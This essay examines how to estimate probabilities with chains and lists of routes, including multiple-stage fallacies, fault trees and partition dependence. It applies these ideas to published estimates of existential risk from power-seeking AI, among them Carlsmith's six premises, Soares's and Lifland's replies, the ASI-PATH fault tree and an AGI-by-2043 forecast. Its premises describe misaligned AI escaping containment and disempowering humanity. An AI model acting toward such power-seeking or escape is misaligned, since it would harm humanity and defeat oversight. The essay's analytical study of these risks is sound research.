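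Soares objects in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that consistent answers don't show whether the probabilities behind them are reasonable. Someone who gives every premise 50% gets a 1 in 64 chance of catastrophe. If she rewords the premises and gives each of them 50% again, she gets a 63 in 64 chance of safety, which matches her first answer whether or not 50% was reasonable.

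Rewording can still catch a mistake if it changes somebody's judgment. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith says he mainly wanted to counter a framing effect, in which people see scepticism as a virtue and so give low probabilities to whatever claims they are shown. Suppose a sceptic gives 40% to any statement about the future of AI. If she is shown the six premises, she arrives at a 0.4% chance of catastrophe. If she is shown the six reasons for safety instead, her 40% for each implies 60% for each premise, and so a 4.7% chance of catastrophe. The two totals differ by a factor of eleven, so she knows that the wording has influenced her.

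This works only if she answers the second set of questions without calculating the answers from the first. Carlsmith was used to thinking in terms of his six premises, and he tried to keep his probabilities consistent across the versions. He doubted that the appendix did much to remove framing effects, though he found the cross-checking somewhat helpful.

The positive version also shows more clearly where an estimator expects safety to come from. Of Carlsmith's 95 percentage points, 66 come from worlds where people can't build the systems by 2070 or where practical alignment isn't much harder. Only about 8 come from people containing a disaster that has already done a trillion dollars of damage. A reader who expected society's main protection to be its response to such a disaster might want to reconsider the earlier premises.

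### Adding the routes that the chain leaves out

Every catastrophe either involves all of the listed stages or happens with at least one of them false. This gives an exact formula:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe with every stage true) + P(catastrophe with some stage false)

For the commuter, the two terms are 54% and the 3% of mornings when she is on time despite a late bus. Multiplying her stages gives only the 54%. Carlsmith's 5.1% is likewise only the first term, so anyone who quotes it as the total risk from power-seeking AI is assuming that the second term is zero. Carlsmith gives several examples of what the second term might include: people might deploy a misaligned system by accident, even though nobody found it attractive to deploy; they might build one out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives; or a system that lacks one of the APS properties might seek power anyway.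 In his exchange with Soares, he adds that people might get alignment wrong even if it turns out to be easy. Soares mostly has accidental deployment in mind, along with strange and surprising violations of some clause in Carlsmith's conditions.

Carlsmith called his allowance of a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't satisfy all his premises "especially unprincipled". He argues that nearly any story of AI catastrophe includes a trillion dollars of damage, the disempowerment of humanity and a ruined future, so premises 4 to 6 exclude very little. He also thinks that premise 1 is close to essential. By his reasoning, most of the catastrophes covered by the allowance would have to happen in worlds where people can build the systems but premise 2 or premise 3 is false.

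According to the table, those worlds have a combined probability of 13.0% + 31.2% = 44.2%. If they add one or two percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, catastrophe happens in about 2% to 5% of them. In worlds where the first three premises are all true, Carlsmith's other numbers imply a probability of 65% × 40% × 95%, or about 25%. His adjustment therefore implies that weak incentives or easier alignment would make the world roughly five to eleven times safer. That fits his remark that he would feel "a *lot* less worried" if he learned that one of his premises was false.

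In the same exchange, Carlsmith says he doesn't think the missing scenarios account for anything close to more than half of the risk. This is a much looser limit than it may seem. To get the total from the product, divide by the fraction of the risk that the chain covers:

total = product / (1 − share of the risk outside the chain)

If half of the risk lies outside, the total is 5.1% / 0.5, or about 10%. An increase of one or two points corresponds to a share of only 16% to 28%. The two remarks are consistent, because Carlsmith offered half as a ceiling, but a reader who remembers only the ceiling could double his estimate without contradicting him. (When he later raised his overall estimate above 10%, he said that his probabilities had shifted, so this calculation doesn't explain the change.)

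An estimator who doesn't know whether to add one point or five can estimate how often power-seeking AI would still cause a catastrophe in the 44.2% of cases where incentives are weak or alignment is not much harder. An answer of 3% adds a little over one point, and an answer of 12% doubles the total. Most people will find this question hard, but it is about a world they can describe, unlike a question about "scenarios that don't fit".

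The outcome has to stay the same throughout the estimate. Carlsmith deliberately excludes catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people, and those in which misaligned systems ruin the future without seeking power. Someone estimating the total risk from AI should include both, but she can't then say that Carlsmith overlooked them or compare her total directly with his.

### Combining routes that overlap

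Some estimators will prefer to list the routes separately rather than make a single adjustment. If no two routes can both happen, the total is the sum of their probabilities. If two can, the estimator subtracts the chance that both happen, as with the two wars in the first section.

Suppose she gives a 6% chance to AI systems taking power for their own purposes and a 4% chance to a small group of people using AI to take power. These figures include a 1% chance that both happen, with the group seizing power and then losing control of its systems. The chance of at least one is 6% + 4% − 1% = 9%.

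With three routes, she subtracts the overlap of each pair and then adds back the worlds where all three happen, because the subtractions have removed those worlds completely. This gets laborious as the list grows. It is easier to take the routes in order and estimate how likely each one is to happen without any of the earlier ones, because the resulting pieces can't overlap. In the example, AI systems take power in 6% of worlds, and people use AI to take power without AI systems doing so in another 3%, for the same total of 9%.

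If the routes are independent, the chance of avoiding both is 94% × 96%, or 90.2%, so the chance of at least one is 9.8%. But she needs separate support for assuming independence. Without that support or an estimate of the overlap, she can conclude from the 6% and the 4% only that the total is between 6% and 10%.

The routes to AI catastrophe are likely to depend on one another. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that a measure that helps with one scenario may make another worse. For example, restricting the most advanced models to governments or trusted companies could reduce some dangers, but it could also help a few people gain too much power, which is a reason to spread access widely instead.

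Adding up the risks from separate routes can overstate the total if the estimator judges each route in the world where it is most likely. Suppose wide access to AI models leads to a 10% chance of catastrophic misuse and a 2% chance of a catastrophic concentration of power, tight restrictions reverse the two figures, and the two catastrophes never both happen. The total risk is then 12% under either policy. But an estimator may picture dangerous models that anyone can download when she thinks about misuse, and a government monopoly when she thinks about concentration of power. She then writes down 10% for each and gets 20%, a risk that neither policy would produce.

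*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) discusses four kinds of route: misaligned systems acting on their own, harmful use by people, failures within organisations, and competition that leads to unsafe deployment. It treats the routes as neither exclusive nor independent, because competition can weaken safeguards and people can misuse systems that also act autonomously. It divides all possible futures into those with and those without one specified event, a civilisation-scale catastrophe, instead of adding up the routes.

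Let C be that catastrophe. Let E be an existential outcome, which for them means human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Let Q be the probability that humanity avoids all three outcomes if C happens. Then:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not C)

Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers, but suppose C has a 20% chance and humanity avoids every existential outcome in 75% of the worlds where it happens. The worlds where C happens then contribute 20% × 25% = 5% to the total existential risk. If there is also a 2% chance that people lose their influence gradually, without any sudden catastrophe, the total is 7%.

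This is the same kind of division as the one between Carlsmith's product and the scenarios outside it, but it uses a single event instead of six premises. The two parts can't overlap, even if their causes are closely connected. The division keeps the estimator from overlooking gradual loss of control, though it doesn't make the 2% any easier to estimate.

The paper also warns against calculating Q by multiplying separate probabilities of avoiding extinction, collapse and disempowerment. Multiplying them is valid only if the three are independent once the catastrophe has happened. Nobody has shown that they are, and a society whose institutions survive is more likely to keep control of its future.

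### Fault trees

Most real disasters involve both events that must all happen and events that can substitute for one another. Engineers represent these combinations with a fault tree, a diagram they have used to study the safety of nuclear power plants, among other things. The outcome to avoid goes at the top, with its possible causes below, joined by gates. The event above an AND gate requires all the events below it, while any one of the events below an OR gate is enough. To estimate the probability of the top event, an analyst works up from the bottom, multiplying conditional probabilities at each AND gate and combining the branches at each OR gate as routes that may overlap.

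Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for AI, which they call ASI-PATH. The letters ASI stand for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that is significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In their model, people build a "seed" AI that improves itself, or designs better successors, until it becomes superintelligent. For this to end in catastrophe, six conditions must all hold:

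- It is possible for AI to become superintelligent in this way.
- People create a seed AI.
- Attempts to contain the AI fail, so that it gains a decisive advantage over humanity.
- Human attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

At this level, the model is a chain like Carlsmith's, and the alternatives appear lower down. A seed AI could have a new design, be a detailed simulation of a human brain, or be something else, so an OR gate joins these possibilities. To simulate a brain, people would have to scan it, convert the scan into a digital model and run the model. The chain therefore contains a set of routes, one of which contains another chain.

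Barrett and Baum also include branches labelled "other" at several points in the tree. An analyst who fills in the numbers has to give each of these branches a probability, even if it is zero, which makes unknown routes harder to forget than in a plain list of premises. Barrett and Baum left all the probabilities blank because they thought estimating them properly would take much more research.

The choice of gates can affect an estimate more than the choice of probabilities. One part of ASI-PATH covers four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI, such as safe goals, or goals that don't change as the system improves itself. Nobody knows whether any one kind would be enough or whether developers would need all four. Suppose each has a 40% chance of failing, independently of the others. If one working measure is enough, disaster requires all four to fail, which has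 a 2.6% chance. If all four are needed, disaster requires only one failure, and the chance rises to 87%.

Barrett and Baum mark such places with a gate labelled "AND/OR?" and suggest giving AND and OR each a probability. If the two are equally likely, the estimate in the example is about 45%. By comparison, lowering each measure's chance of failing from 40% to 30% would only reduce the 87% to 76%.

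Writers can easily confuse the two gates in ordinary prose. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on the AI's self-improvement fail *or* if people fail to contain the resulting superintelligence, which describes an OR gate. In the next sentence, they explain that the AI gains its advantage if it becomes superintelligent *and* nobody contains it, which describes an AND gate. If each safeguard had an independent 50% chance of failing, containment would fail 75% of the time with an OR gate and 25% with an AND gate.

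### Whether survival or catastrophe has more requirements

Soares mainly objects to the choice of gates in Carlsmith's estimate. Carlsmith makes catastrophe depend on six conditions, so humanity avoids it if any one of them turns out false. Soares thinks survival is the outcome that depends on many conditions. Writing under his forum name, So8res (2022), he also argues in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* that most possible outcomes are ruinous and that people would have to follow a narrow course to avoid them. He puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes at over 90%.

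An estimator could instead build a chain that ends in survival. In Soares's illustration, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and the research culture takes alignment seriously and handles it competently. Someone trying to sound uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival and leave a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Soares says that these are not his own numbers. He wants to show that the same cautious-looking probabilities can produce a low risk or a high one, depending on which outcome the estimator puts at the end of the chain. He argues that an honest test would compare a chain leading to catastrophe with one leading to survival.

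Carlsmith found this example helpful, but replied that survival clearly doesn't need all three conditions. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. In his own estimate, he also gives a 35% chance that nobody will be able to build the systems by 2070, in which case humanity gets to 2070 without solving alignment. Soares's 22.5% is therefore too low as an estimate of survival, and Carlsmith's 5.1% is too low as an estimate of total risk, because each chain leaves out some ways of reaching its outcome.

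The two chains are still useful together, because an estimator can work out what she would have to believe to accept both. In worlds where people can build the systems, Carlsmith's other five probabilities give a 7.9% risk of catastrophe. Suppose she also gives Soares's three conditions a 22.5% chance of all holding in those worlds, which leaves a 77.5% chance that at least one is missing. To keep her total at 7.9%, she has to think that catastrophe happens in at most about 10% of the worlds where a condition is missing, and in fewer if it sometimes happens even when all three hold.

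She may find 10% reasonable, perhaps because she expects people to notice problems and correct them in time. Or she may realise that she considers a short preparation period, a hard alignment problem or a careless research culture much more dangerous than that. In that case she should raise one of the probabilities in Carlsmith's chain or change what she believes about the three conditions. This check can reveal a disagreement that subtracting Carlsmith's numbers from 100% cannot.

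Soares's estimate shows that a chain of premises leading to catastrophe can produce a high probability. Using a three-premise version of Carlsmith's argument, he assigns the premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He suspects this is too low, partly because it omits catastrophes outside the three premises. His estimate differs from Carlsmith's 5% mainly because they disagree about how hard alignment is and how people would respond to early failures.

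Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, objected to how it framed the task. Carlsmith asks how humanity might avoid a catastrophe. Lifland would rather ask how it might reach a stable state in which such a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He compares this to a strategy board game, where players aim for positions from which they can expect to win. He thinks Carlsmith's framing makes estimates too low, for two reasons.

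First, humanity is safe only if nobody anywhere deploys an AI system that takes over, but a reader who works through the six premises may ask only whether one system, or one group of systems, would do so. If 20 developers each have an independent 98% chance of never deploying such a system, the probability that none of them ever does is only 67%. Second, if it is hard to stop new developers from making the same mistake, some of the premises may deserve very high probabilities, which people are reluctant to give.

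Carlsmith answered that estimating the chance of a very good future would bring in too many other issues, including misuse of aligned AI, mediocre outcomes and risks unrelated to AI. He agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state in which nobody deploys AI systems that disempower humanity. Lifland replied that even someone concerned only with obvious catastrophes needs to know which states would be stable enough to prevent them. Lifland seems right on this narrower point. Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises cover every developer, but their wording doesn't prompt a reader to count developers or ask what would stop the next one.

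Lifland nevertheless used Carlsmith's six premises for his own estimate. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%, and he put the probability of any existential catastrophe involving AI at about 35% to 40%. Like Soares, he got a much higher result than Carlsmith from the same kind of chain.

Carlsmith replied to Soares that some claims really do have many requirements, and gave the example of a person who wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark. An estimator should try to show exactly as many requirements as the claim has. Soares agreed that some arguments are conjunctive and others disjunctive, but still thought that Carlsmith had chosen the wrong form for survival. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* argues that Carlsmith's model is biased towards optimism because it makes survival disjunctive,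 but that replacing it with a pessimistic model in which survival is conjunctive is not the solution.

Carlsmith also argued that most of his credence in catastrophe passes through his premises. This is a good answer to the objection that he overlooked half of the routes. It doesn't resolve Soares's worry about the probabilities within the chain, and neither would adding more routes. If the stages share a common cause, the later conditional probabilities should be very high, and Soares saw no sign that Carlsmith had raised them enough.

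One of Carlsmith's suggestions addresses both problems. If an underlying factor connects the stages, the estimator can make it an explicit premise and estimate the risk with and without it. Carlsmith suggested fast growth in AI abilities and general incompetence in society's response as candidates. Suppose the estimator gives a 30% chance to AI abilities growing extremely fast, and thinks catastrophe has a 20% chance if they do and a 5% chance if they don't. Her total is 30% × 20% + 70% × 5% = 9.5%. She no longer has to adjust each later stage for something she has only imagined, and her total includes the catastrophes that happen without fast growth.

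### How a long list of routes can inflate a risk

A list of routes can exaggerate a risk, just as a long chain can understate one. Suppose an estimator lists ten ways a safety effort could fail and gives each a 5% chance. If she treats them as independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A critic who examined the ten estimates one at a time might accept them all because each is small.

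ASI-PATH contains a list of this length. For each broad approach to giving AI safe goals, Barrett and Baum list five kinds of failure: nobody tries the approach, the theory is wrong, developers implement it badly, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. Each can happen before or during the AI's rapid self-improvement, which makes ten entries under OR gates. But these entries are not independent. Developers can't implement an approach badly if nobody tries it, and developers who rely on a mistaken theory before the self-improvement may well still rely on it during it.

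This reverse multiple-stage fallacy has the same causes as the original. People hesitate to give probabilities near 0%, so every route they think of gets a few per cent. If the ten failures above had a 1% chance each, the chance of at least one would be less than 10%, even if they were independent. People also forget to condition, overlooking that the absence of one route may make the others less likely.

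Suppose all ten routes depend on whether developers are careless, and there is a 10% chance that they are. If they are careless, each route has an independent 50% chance of happening. If they are careful, none of the routes can happen. Each route then has a 5% chance overall, as the estimator said, but the chance that at least one happens is just under 10%. Her 40% is about four times too high, even though her estimate for each route is correct.

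Arguments of this kind often appear without numbers. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says the hypothesis that AI capable of science and engineering could quickly outperform humans has "a disjunctive character". It argues that AI would have many advantages, such as speed and mathematical ability, and that any one of them would be enough. If that is true, someone who doubts the hypothesis has to doubt all of the advantages. But one fact could weaken several of them together. If computing power turned out to be scarce, for example, AI systems might be both slower than expected and harder to scale up. Without probabilities, readers can't tell how much a long list of advantages should persuade them.

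The remedy, as with any overlapping routes, is to take them in order and give each a probability assuming that none of the earlier ones has happened. In the example with careless developers, the first route has a 5% chance. If it doesn't happen, the developers are probably careful, so the chance of the second falls to 2.6%. If that doesn't happen either, the chance of the third is 1.4%. An estimator who gives the tenth route 5%, assuming the first nine haven't happened, should be able to explain what makes it so different from the others.

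## Changing the number of stages

Describing the path to a catastrophe in more detail doesn't make the catastrophe less likely. If an estimator splits a stage in two, or merges two stages into one, without changing what has to happen, her overall probability should stay the same. In the commuter example, merging the punctual bus (80%) and the train (90%) gives a single stage with a probability of 72%. Multiplying that by 75% for the walk gives 54%, as before.

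When someone splits a stage of probability p into k parts, the parts have to multiply to p:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

If a stage with probability p is split into k parts, each conditional on the ones before it, the parts' probabilities must multiply to p, so their geometric mean is p^(1/k). For a stage with a probability of 80%, the geometric mean is 89% with two parts, 95% with four and 98% with ten.

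Splitting a claim into more stages soon requires average probabilities so high that people may be uncomfortable stating them. Suppose a claim is 90% likely, and someone who doubts it divides it into 24 smaller claims that must all be true. The 24 probabilities must average about 99.6% for their product to be 90%. Giving each one 95% may sound generous, but it reduces the product to 29%, because 5% doubt about each part is more than eleven times the 0.44% average that a 90% total allows.

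Routes follow a similar rule, except that their probabilities are added rather than multiplied. If an estimator splits a route with a 6% chance into four versions that can't overlap, the four probabilities have to add up to 6%, so they average 1.5%.

As with the reworded premises, the test works only if the estimator judges the merged stage afresh instead of calculating its probability from her old answers. She also has to merge the stages without dropping any of their requirements. Dropping a requirement lets more scenarios count, so the total can only rise or stay the same.

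### A three-premise version of the same argument

In the appendix to his report, Carlsmith restates his argument with three premises.

| Premise (all by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier ones | What it replaces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | Premise 1 |
| 2. It is much harder to build practically aligned ones than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 35% | Premises 2 and 3, without the requirement of strong incentives |
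| 3. Deployed misaligned systems disempower humans on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe | 20% | Premises 4, 5 and 6 |

The product is 4.55%, compared with 5.14% for the six premises. Carlsmith reports both as about 5%, which hides a small inconsistency.

Any catastrophe that satisfies the six premises also satisfies these three. By definition, a deployed system that seeks power in misaligned ways is practically misaligned, and an existential catastrophe that disempowers nearly everyone is on the scale that the last premise requires. The shorter version also covers catastrophes in which people build the systems without strong incentives. Its probability should therefore be at least as high as the longer version's, but the estimate is 0.6 percentage points lower.

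Carlsmith doesn't make this comparison, but readers can use his numbers to find where the conflict lies. In the six-premise version, strong incentives and difficult alignment occur together in 80% × 40% = 32% of the worlds where people can build the systems. To reach 35%, the other three percentage points have to come from the 20% of those worlds without strong incentives, so alignment must be much harder in 15% of them. This fits his explanation in a footnote that he lowered the figure from 40% to 35% because, without strong incentives, fewer misaligned systems would look attractive enough to deploy.

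The 20% doesn't fit. Of every 35 worlds that reach the last premise, 32 have strong incentives. In those worlds, his original premises 4 to 6 imply a 65% × 40% × 95% = 24.7% chance of catastrophe. Even if no catastrophe ever happened in the other three worlds, the average over all 35 would be:

(0.32 × 0.247) / 0.35 = 22.6%

So his six premises commit him to at least 22.6% for a stage to which he gives 20%.

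The error is tiny by his own standards. He gives every probability as a multiple of 5%, and the two multiples closest to 22.6%, 20% and 25%, would produce totals of 4.6% and 5.7%. Elsewhere in the report, he says that small differences "are in the noise anyway" and that his central estimate moves between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he has been thinking about.

The direction of the difference matters more than its size, because the shorter version should have come out clearly higher if the extra stages had lowered his six-premise estimate. This is only weak evidence that they didn't, since he already knew the longer version's total and was trying to be consistent with it. A reader who has never seen the six premises could give a more independent answer to the merged question of how likely a catastrophe is by 2070 if people can build these systems and alignment is much harder.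 Soares gave 95% to the last premise of a three-premise version, so a disagreement that the longer version spreads over three stages is easy to see in a single number.

Carlsmith suggests that somebody might also expand the argument into many more premises, to expose requirements hidden in the existing ones, but he doesn't attempt it. Premise 5, at 40%, would be a natural place to start. An estimator could split it into three parts: society responds inadequately to the first trillion dollars of damage, the systems go on to gain power over nearly everyone, and nobody ever takes it back. For the parts to multiply to 40%, her three answers should average about 74%. If they average 60%, the premise comes to about 22%, and either the original 40% was too high or her estimates for the parts are too low.

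### Ten requirements for AGI by 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) uses a much longer chain. It multiplies ten conditional probabilities to estimate a 0.4% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043. The essay was an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest that defined AGI, roughly, as AI that can quickly and cheaply learn to do nearly all economically valuable tasks at human cost or less. The judges' own estimates of the probability ranged from about 10% to 45%.

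The ten fall into three groups, which an estimator can treat as three larger stages.

| Merged stage | Original stages | Product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Algorithms for AGI (60%); a way for it to learn faster than humans (40%) | 24% |
| Hardware | Running costs below $25 an hour for the work of one person (16%); cheap, good robots at scale (60%); enough chips and electricity (46%) | 4.4% |
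| No derailment | By regulation (70%), by delay that AI itself causes (90%), by war (70%), by pandemics (90%) or by severe depressions (95%) | 38% |

Would a forecaster give these three answers if asked directly? The 24% seems easy to accept, even without having seen the parts, though she might ask why algorithms good enough for AGI would so often lack a fast way to learn.

The 38% implies a 62% chance that, in a world otherwise on track for transformative AGI by 2043, something on the list stops it from arriving in time. War and regulation account for most of this, since the probability of avoiding both is only 49%, a figure that someone pessimistic about Taiwan might accept. But the order of the stages is awkward. Read literally, the five derailments come after people have already achieved cheap AGI, good robots and mass production of chips by 2043, and a war can't prevent something that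 has already happened. In a footnote, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow that some stages might make more sense in a different order. The calculation works if the technical stages mean "this would happen if nothing derailed progress", so an estimator checking their numbers should read them that way.

The 4.4% is the hardest figure to imagine anyone volunteering. It implies that even if the algorithms and training methods existed, the chance of having cheap enough computing, enough robots and enough chips by 2043 would be less than one in twenty. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue in detail for the lowest of the three estimates behind it, the 16% for cheap enough computing. They guess that AGI would need about as much computation as a human brain, give or take a factor of 10,000, with a 20% chance that the true figure lies outside that range. They also estimate that current hardware is about 100,000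 times less cost-efficient than a brain and will improve at most a hundredfold within 15 years. They combine the two distributions to get 16%, so it doesn't look like the result of avoiding a high answer.

Accepting the 16% would rule out most of the judges' range, because a chain can't be more probable than its least probable stage. The other nine stages, which average 66%, reduce the total by another factor of 40. The total would be 2.1% if they averaged 80%, and 6.2% if they averaged 90%. The conclusion that transformative AGI by 2043 is unlikely therefore depends mainly on one well-argued stage, but putting the probability below 1% also depends on the middling estimates for the other nine.

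For pandemics, the essay shows how such an answer comes about. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders divide pandemics into natural and engineered ones. They put the chance of an engineered pandemic that kills about 1% of humanity at roughly 3% over 20 years. Some pandemics wouldn't delay AGI, they note, but they also expect better biotechnology and AI to make attacks easier, and they settle on a 5% chance of delay. They give natural pandemics another 5%, for a total of about 10%, saying they "find it hard to have confidence approaching 100%". Perhaps they would also have said 10% for pandemics as a single category, but Yudkowsky warned about this reluctance to give probabilities near 100%.

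### Their defence of the framework

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipate this criticism. They concede that a framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds", mention Silver's forecast of Trump's chances as a warning, and give three reasons for thinking they have avoided his mistake.

They argue that their stages are too general to leave out other routes. For example, they don't assume any particular algorithm. Their one strong assumption, which they defend at length, is that AGI by 2043 would run on semiconductor chips powered by electricity. This argument is reasonable for most of the stages. The robot stage is more doubtful, because some readers would call AI transformative if it did all office work and no manual work, though the contest's wording, "nearly all" valuable tasks, supports keeping it. Anyone who disagrees can set that stage to 100%, as the essay suggests, but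 this raises the total only to 0.7%.

They also say that they took conditioning seriously. In a world on track for AGI, they expect people to build chip factories and power plants much faster than today, which raises their estimate for that stage. They also expect higher risks of war and regulation, because governments would feel threatened, which lowers their estimates for those stages. So their conditional probabilities differ from their marginal ones in both directions. Many estimators can't show such differences, but the differences don't prove that the updates were large enough.

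"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" makes its most original defence by applying the same framework to 2100. It raises most of the probabilities to between 85% and 99%, drops the stage about fast learning because there would be plenty of time, and gets 41%. The paper presents this as evidence that the low figure for 2043 comes from the short deadline and not from the method.

The nine remaining stages in the 2100 estimate average about 90%, which answers the charge of being unwilling to give high probabilities. The 2100 estimate also limits how large a bias affecting every stage equally could be. If such a bias had turned a correct estimate of 10% into 0.4%, each of the ten stages would be about 28% below its correct value. Correcting the 2100 stages for the same bias would push their combined probability far above 100%, which is impossible.

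But a bias can differ between the two dates. Forecasters may say 95% when the deadline is nearly eight decades away, but only 60% or 70% when it is close and the evidence is thin. The 2100 estimate also doesn't help with missing routes or incomplete updating, since both totals came from the same stages and the same habits of thought.

Merging the 2100 stages even suggests that the 41% may be too low. The chances of avoiding each of the five derailments multiply to 72%, leaving a 28% chance that at least one prevents transformative AGI by 2100. Yet Allyn-Feuer and Sanders write that a war, pandemic or depression could halt progress for decades without preventing AGI by 2100, and that only a lasting loss of ability or interest would matter. If 28% is too high for the risk of such a loss, the total should be higher than 41%, reaching 57% if the risk of derailment were zero.

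Some of the essay's assumptions are also dated. In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected growth in AI spending to slow, and predicted that nobody would spend $1 trillion on a single model by 2030. That prediction may still prove right, but Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies planned to raise their capital spending by 77% in a year. This is a reason to raise the essay's 46% estimate for chips and electricity. Raising it to 100% would only lift the total from 0.4% to 0.9%, so even a large surprise about one of the ten stages has little effect on the total.

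### Why people's answers depend on the division

Psychologists have found that the probabilities people give depend on how someone else has divided up the possibilities. Fox and Clemen, in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, showed that people are biased towards giving every listed event the same probability. They call this partition dependence, a partition being a list of possibilities that don't overlap and leave nothing out. They suspect that people start by giving each of the K listed events a probability of 1/K, known as the ignorance prior, and then don't adjust enough for what they know.

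A stage in a chain is a question with two possible answers, so its ignorance prior is 50%. Someone who adjusts too little from there will give 80% where she should give 90%, and 40% where she should give less. To see what this does to a chain, suppose that every answer is a mixture of three parts correct probability and one part 50%:

stated probability = 0.75 × correct probability + 0.25 × 50%

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a similar model, in which a judgment combines the support for an event with a prior belief. The weights in this example are invented. The table gives the total this estimator would reach for two outcomes, with correct probabilities of 90% and 5%, if she divided each into equally probable stages.

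| Number of stages | Total when the correct answer is 90% | Total when the correct answer is 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 16% |
| 3 | 61% | 6.5% |
| 6 | 41% | 3.8% |
| 12 | 18% | 1.6% |
| 24 | 3.7% | 0.3% |

For the likely outcome, each additional stage makes the estimate worse. For the unlikely outcome, a direct question gives an answer that is three times too high, while a chain of twelve stages gives one that is three times too low. The errors roughly cancel at four stages, because the correct probability for each stage is then close to 50%. If the overall estimate falls as stages are added, the estimator's answers depend on how the outcome is divided, but the shortest version isn't necessarily the most accurate.

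People won't follow this formula. Nobody gives 87% to a step that is obviously certain, so a long chain of trivial steps lowers the overall estimate less than the table suggests. The pull towards 50% should be strongest when an estimator knows little about a stage, which is common in forecasts about AI.

Partition dependence also affects lists of outcomes. Suppose the correct probability of a catastrophe is 5%, and the same estimator now gives each item on a list a weighted average of its correct probability and an equal share of the total probability. If the list contains the catastrophe and ten ways for things to go well, she gives the catastrophe 6%. If it contains ten kinds of catastrophe and one entry for everything going well, her probabilities for the ten kinds add up to 26%.

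In an appendix to their essay, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders come close to reasoning this way on purpose. They describe 20 futures without transformative AGI by 2043 and two with it, which they say might suggest a neutral starting guess of 2/22, or 9%. They admit that listing the futures the other way round would suggest 91%, and say they only want to challenge the idea that 0.4% is a bolder claim than 20%. But they then argue that the odds are probably low because many more paths fail than succeed and no single path deserves much confidence. That argument depends on how they count the paths. Several of their 20 failures are forms of war, such as an invasion of Taiwan, a world war and an attack on the country that invents AGI. Merging these would lower the count without changing the risk of war.

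A related effect comes from *unpacking* an event, which means naming some of the specific ways it could happen. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) proposes that people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. In one of their examples, participants put the chance that a death in the United States was from natural causes at 58%. Others judged the components separately and gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, for a total of 73%. Unpacking the alternatives to an event instead lowers the event's judged probability.

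A list of routes can therefore inflate a risk estimate even when the routes don't overlap, which adds to the reverse multiple-stage fallacy. An estimator who asks separately about misaligned AI, engineered pandemics, AI-assisted coups and everything else will probably reach a higher total than one who asks about AI catastrophe as a whole. Someone who lists many reasons for safety will probably reach a lower estimate of the risk. Asking about an event and its opposite doesn't reveal the problem, because judgments of just two alternatives do add up to 100%, according to *Support Theory*. The effect is weaker when people estimate frequencies instead of probabilities, which is another reason to ask how many worlds out of 100 would end in each way.

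Engineers' fault trees are subject to the same effects. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked people to evaluate trees of reasons why a car might fail to start. When the researchers split one branch into two, people judged that cause to be more important. When the researchers left branches out, people were "quite insensitive" to what was missing, according to the abstract.

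That insensitivity is especially worrying for estimates of AI risk. Suppose battery, fuel and ignition trouble each cause 25% of failures, and everything else causes the remaining 25%. If someone removes ignition trouble from the diagram, the share for "everything else" should double to 50%. People who don't notice the omission will leave it too low and spread the missing probability over the branches they can see. An "other" branch, like those in ASI-PATH, therefore doesn't fully protect an estimator from forgotten routes, because she still has to think about what belongs in it.

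In the same experiments, Fischhoff and colleagues found that adding detail to the whole tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects on people's judgments. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a later replication attempt of a 2003 experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich, supported partition dependence but found it more sensitive to context than the researchers had expected. These studies are not a sound basis for calculating a correction to Carlsmith's six premises or to a chain of ten. They do show that the way a risk is divided into stages can influence the estimate, so it is worth trying another division.

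Giving a range for each stage doesn't remove the influence either. In *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, people without special training gave a lower and an upper probability for each event, and their ranges still depended on the number of events listed. If an estimator reports "50% to 80%" for every stage to allow for her uncertainty, both ends of the range can still be too close to 50%.

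### When to split and when to merge

Splitting a stage helps when its parts call for different evidence. For example, the cost of running AGI depends on how much computation it needs and how fast hardware improves, which a forecaster can study separately. Splitting also helps when two people disagree about a stage and can't say why, or when a direct answer would leave out a requirement, as when the commuter forgets about her train.

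Merging is better when the estimator can't explain how one stage would change her view of the next. If she is unsure how having good robots would change her estimate for chip production, she can ask a single question about both instead of guessing a conditional probability. She should also merge stages that nearly always happen together. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders similarly suggest that readers who think some of the paper's stages are highly correlated keep the least likely one and set the others to 100%.

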